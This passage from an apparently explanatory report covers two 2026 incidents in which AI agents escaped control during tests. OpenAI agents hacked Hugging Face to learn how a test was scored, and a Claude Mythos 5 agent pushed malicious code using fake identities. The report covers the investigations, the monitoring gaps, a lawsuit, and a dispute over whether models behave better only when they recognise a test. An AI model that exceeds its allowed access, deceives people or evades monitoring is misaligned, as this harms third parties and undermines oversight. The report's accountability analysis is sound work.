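On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They analyzed about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files, and interviewed nine researchers, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

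OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, for which it supplied about 285 records. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited the investigators back twice and gave them many more records. This reflects well on OpenAI, but METR would have understood much less if the company had kept to its first plan.

METR took no fee, as usual, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the investigators spent the credits on a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. They needed AI because there was too much material for them to read in the time they had. METR found errors in the AI's analysis and expects there were others it didn't catch.

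The inquiry improved on the first public explanation of the attack. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as trying to steal the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they wrongly believed that a correct answer would not be enough. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their main reason for attacking. OpenAI's August account agrees with METR's findings but drew partly on METR's work.

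However, OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies. The report can therefore explain what the agents did but not why OpenAI failed to stop them, which a regulator would probably ask first.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general terms of the inquiry. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

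### California's subpoena and lawsuit

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. His office issued a subpoena ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role. The office already had some influence over the company. When it cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, it signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

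On November 16 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC for unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither claim depends on an AI-specific law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices.

California also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as reported by Xinhua. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the state, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

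OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He said it had also engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No ruling had been reported by early December, so the state's claims remain allegations.

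If the state's figures are right, the public had heard about only a third of the incidents. Some of the others may have been harmless, such as an agent briefly reaching a website it should not have used. Outsiders cannot judge this without the details that California says OpenAI withheld. The state says its investigators obtained a count but not the records behind it. A subpoena may therefore achieve little until a court enforces it.

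The possible fines are hard to predict because California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it is unclear how many violations a court would count. If it counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, about as much as the credits OpenAI gave METR. It could count many more, for instance by treating each misleading statement separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order, which would probably matter more than the fines.

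### A test run by the British state

Between July 25 and 28, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running the test. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28. Within an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs of the same challenge and found 19 unauthorized actions in ten of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

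The institute published its account on August 4. It had already told GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. The AI Incident Database then added a permanent public entry for the case, *Incident 1633*, which would have been difficult if the institute had not disclosed it.

The institute accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider these choices as models improved. A mistake in some of the instructions also made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its task. The institute had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the test, so the activity continued for up to three days before general security monitoring detected it.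 State testing can therefore expose the public to the risks being measured.

The institute said staff would now have to justify internet access for each test. It also promised live monitoring, checks that agents can solve each task as intended, and a review of past tests for similar behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests. In August the institute was discussing an independent review with METR.

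On October 23 the institute and Anthropic published separate studies of why the model had behaved this way. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reported. The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

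Publishing two studies let readers see where the tester and the developer disagreed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in both studies, but the two organizations disagreed over whether this was due to better training or to the models recognizing that they were being tested. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first explanation. If the second is correct, the improvement might not last outside tests.

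Anthropic made its main changes after four other incidents, in which its models entered outside systems during tests built by a contractor. It has since added monitoring and tests for such behavior, and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. It also agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks. In July, Anthropic had been too lenient in describing the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, and it later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

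The institute could stop the test without anyone's permission because it controlled the computers. But it had no legal power to make Anthropic submit its models for testing. In September the company released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the British testers, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The decision may have had nothing to do with the incident.

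### Who performed each duty

| Duty | Hugging Face incident | British test |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules for the test | OpenAI, under its own policies | The institute, under its own procedures |
| Testing | OpenAI, with full control of its models | The institute, with access the developers had granted |
| Stopping the activity | Hugging Face after about two days, on its own servers; OpenAI from July 19, on its own systems | The institute, within an hour of the alert, on its own systems |
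| Telling the public | Hugging Face, three days after cutting the agents off; OpenAI, two days after its alert | The institute, seven days after the alert |
| Investigating | OpenAI published after five weeks; California used a subpoena after ten; the AI Office used its legal powers in October | The institute and Anthropic published full studies after 12 weeks, both voluntarily |
| Verifying the account | METR, within four weeks, by invitation and only on the agents' behavior | The institute and Anthropic each studied the same behavior |
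| Imposing a sanction | California sued after 17 weeks; only the court can order penalties | Nobody, as far as is public |
| Helping those affected | OpenAI notified Hugging Face and other services, with no known order to do so | The institute notified GitHub and others within a week, also without a known order |

The parties that controlled the computers could act within hours or days of noticing a problem, while officials with legal power over OpenAI needed months, partly because they had to learn what had happened before accusing anyone. The officials could not have stopped this attack, but they may still influence how the company runs its next tests.

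### Limits of the comparison

The institute stopped its agents faster than OpenAI did, but its problem was much smaller and it had given its agents internet access itself. OpenAI had to stop hundreds of cooperating agents that had escaped their restrictions. The difference in speed therefore does not show that states are better testers than companies.

It is also unclear how much outside pressure changed OpenAI's behavior. The company had paused some training and announced new safeguards by August 26, before California's subpoena and the AI Office's October requests, so those demands cannot have directly caused the changes, although OpenAI may have expected legal trouble.

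Hugging Face had a capable security team, and the software project had a careful maintainer. Less watchful victims might not have noticed the attacks, so these two well-known cases cannot show how many similar incidents remain undiscovered.

Both cases also began with hacking tests in which the testers had removed safeguards. They offer very little evidence about who should deal with harm that builds up slowly among ordinary users, such as bad medical advice or unfair decisions about job applicants. Such harm may not set off a security alert, and a patient or an applicant may have no logs to show an investigator.
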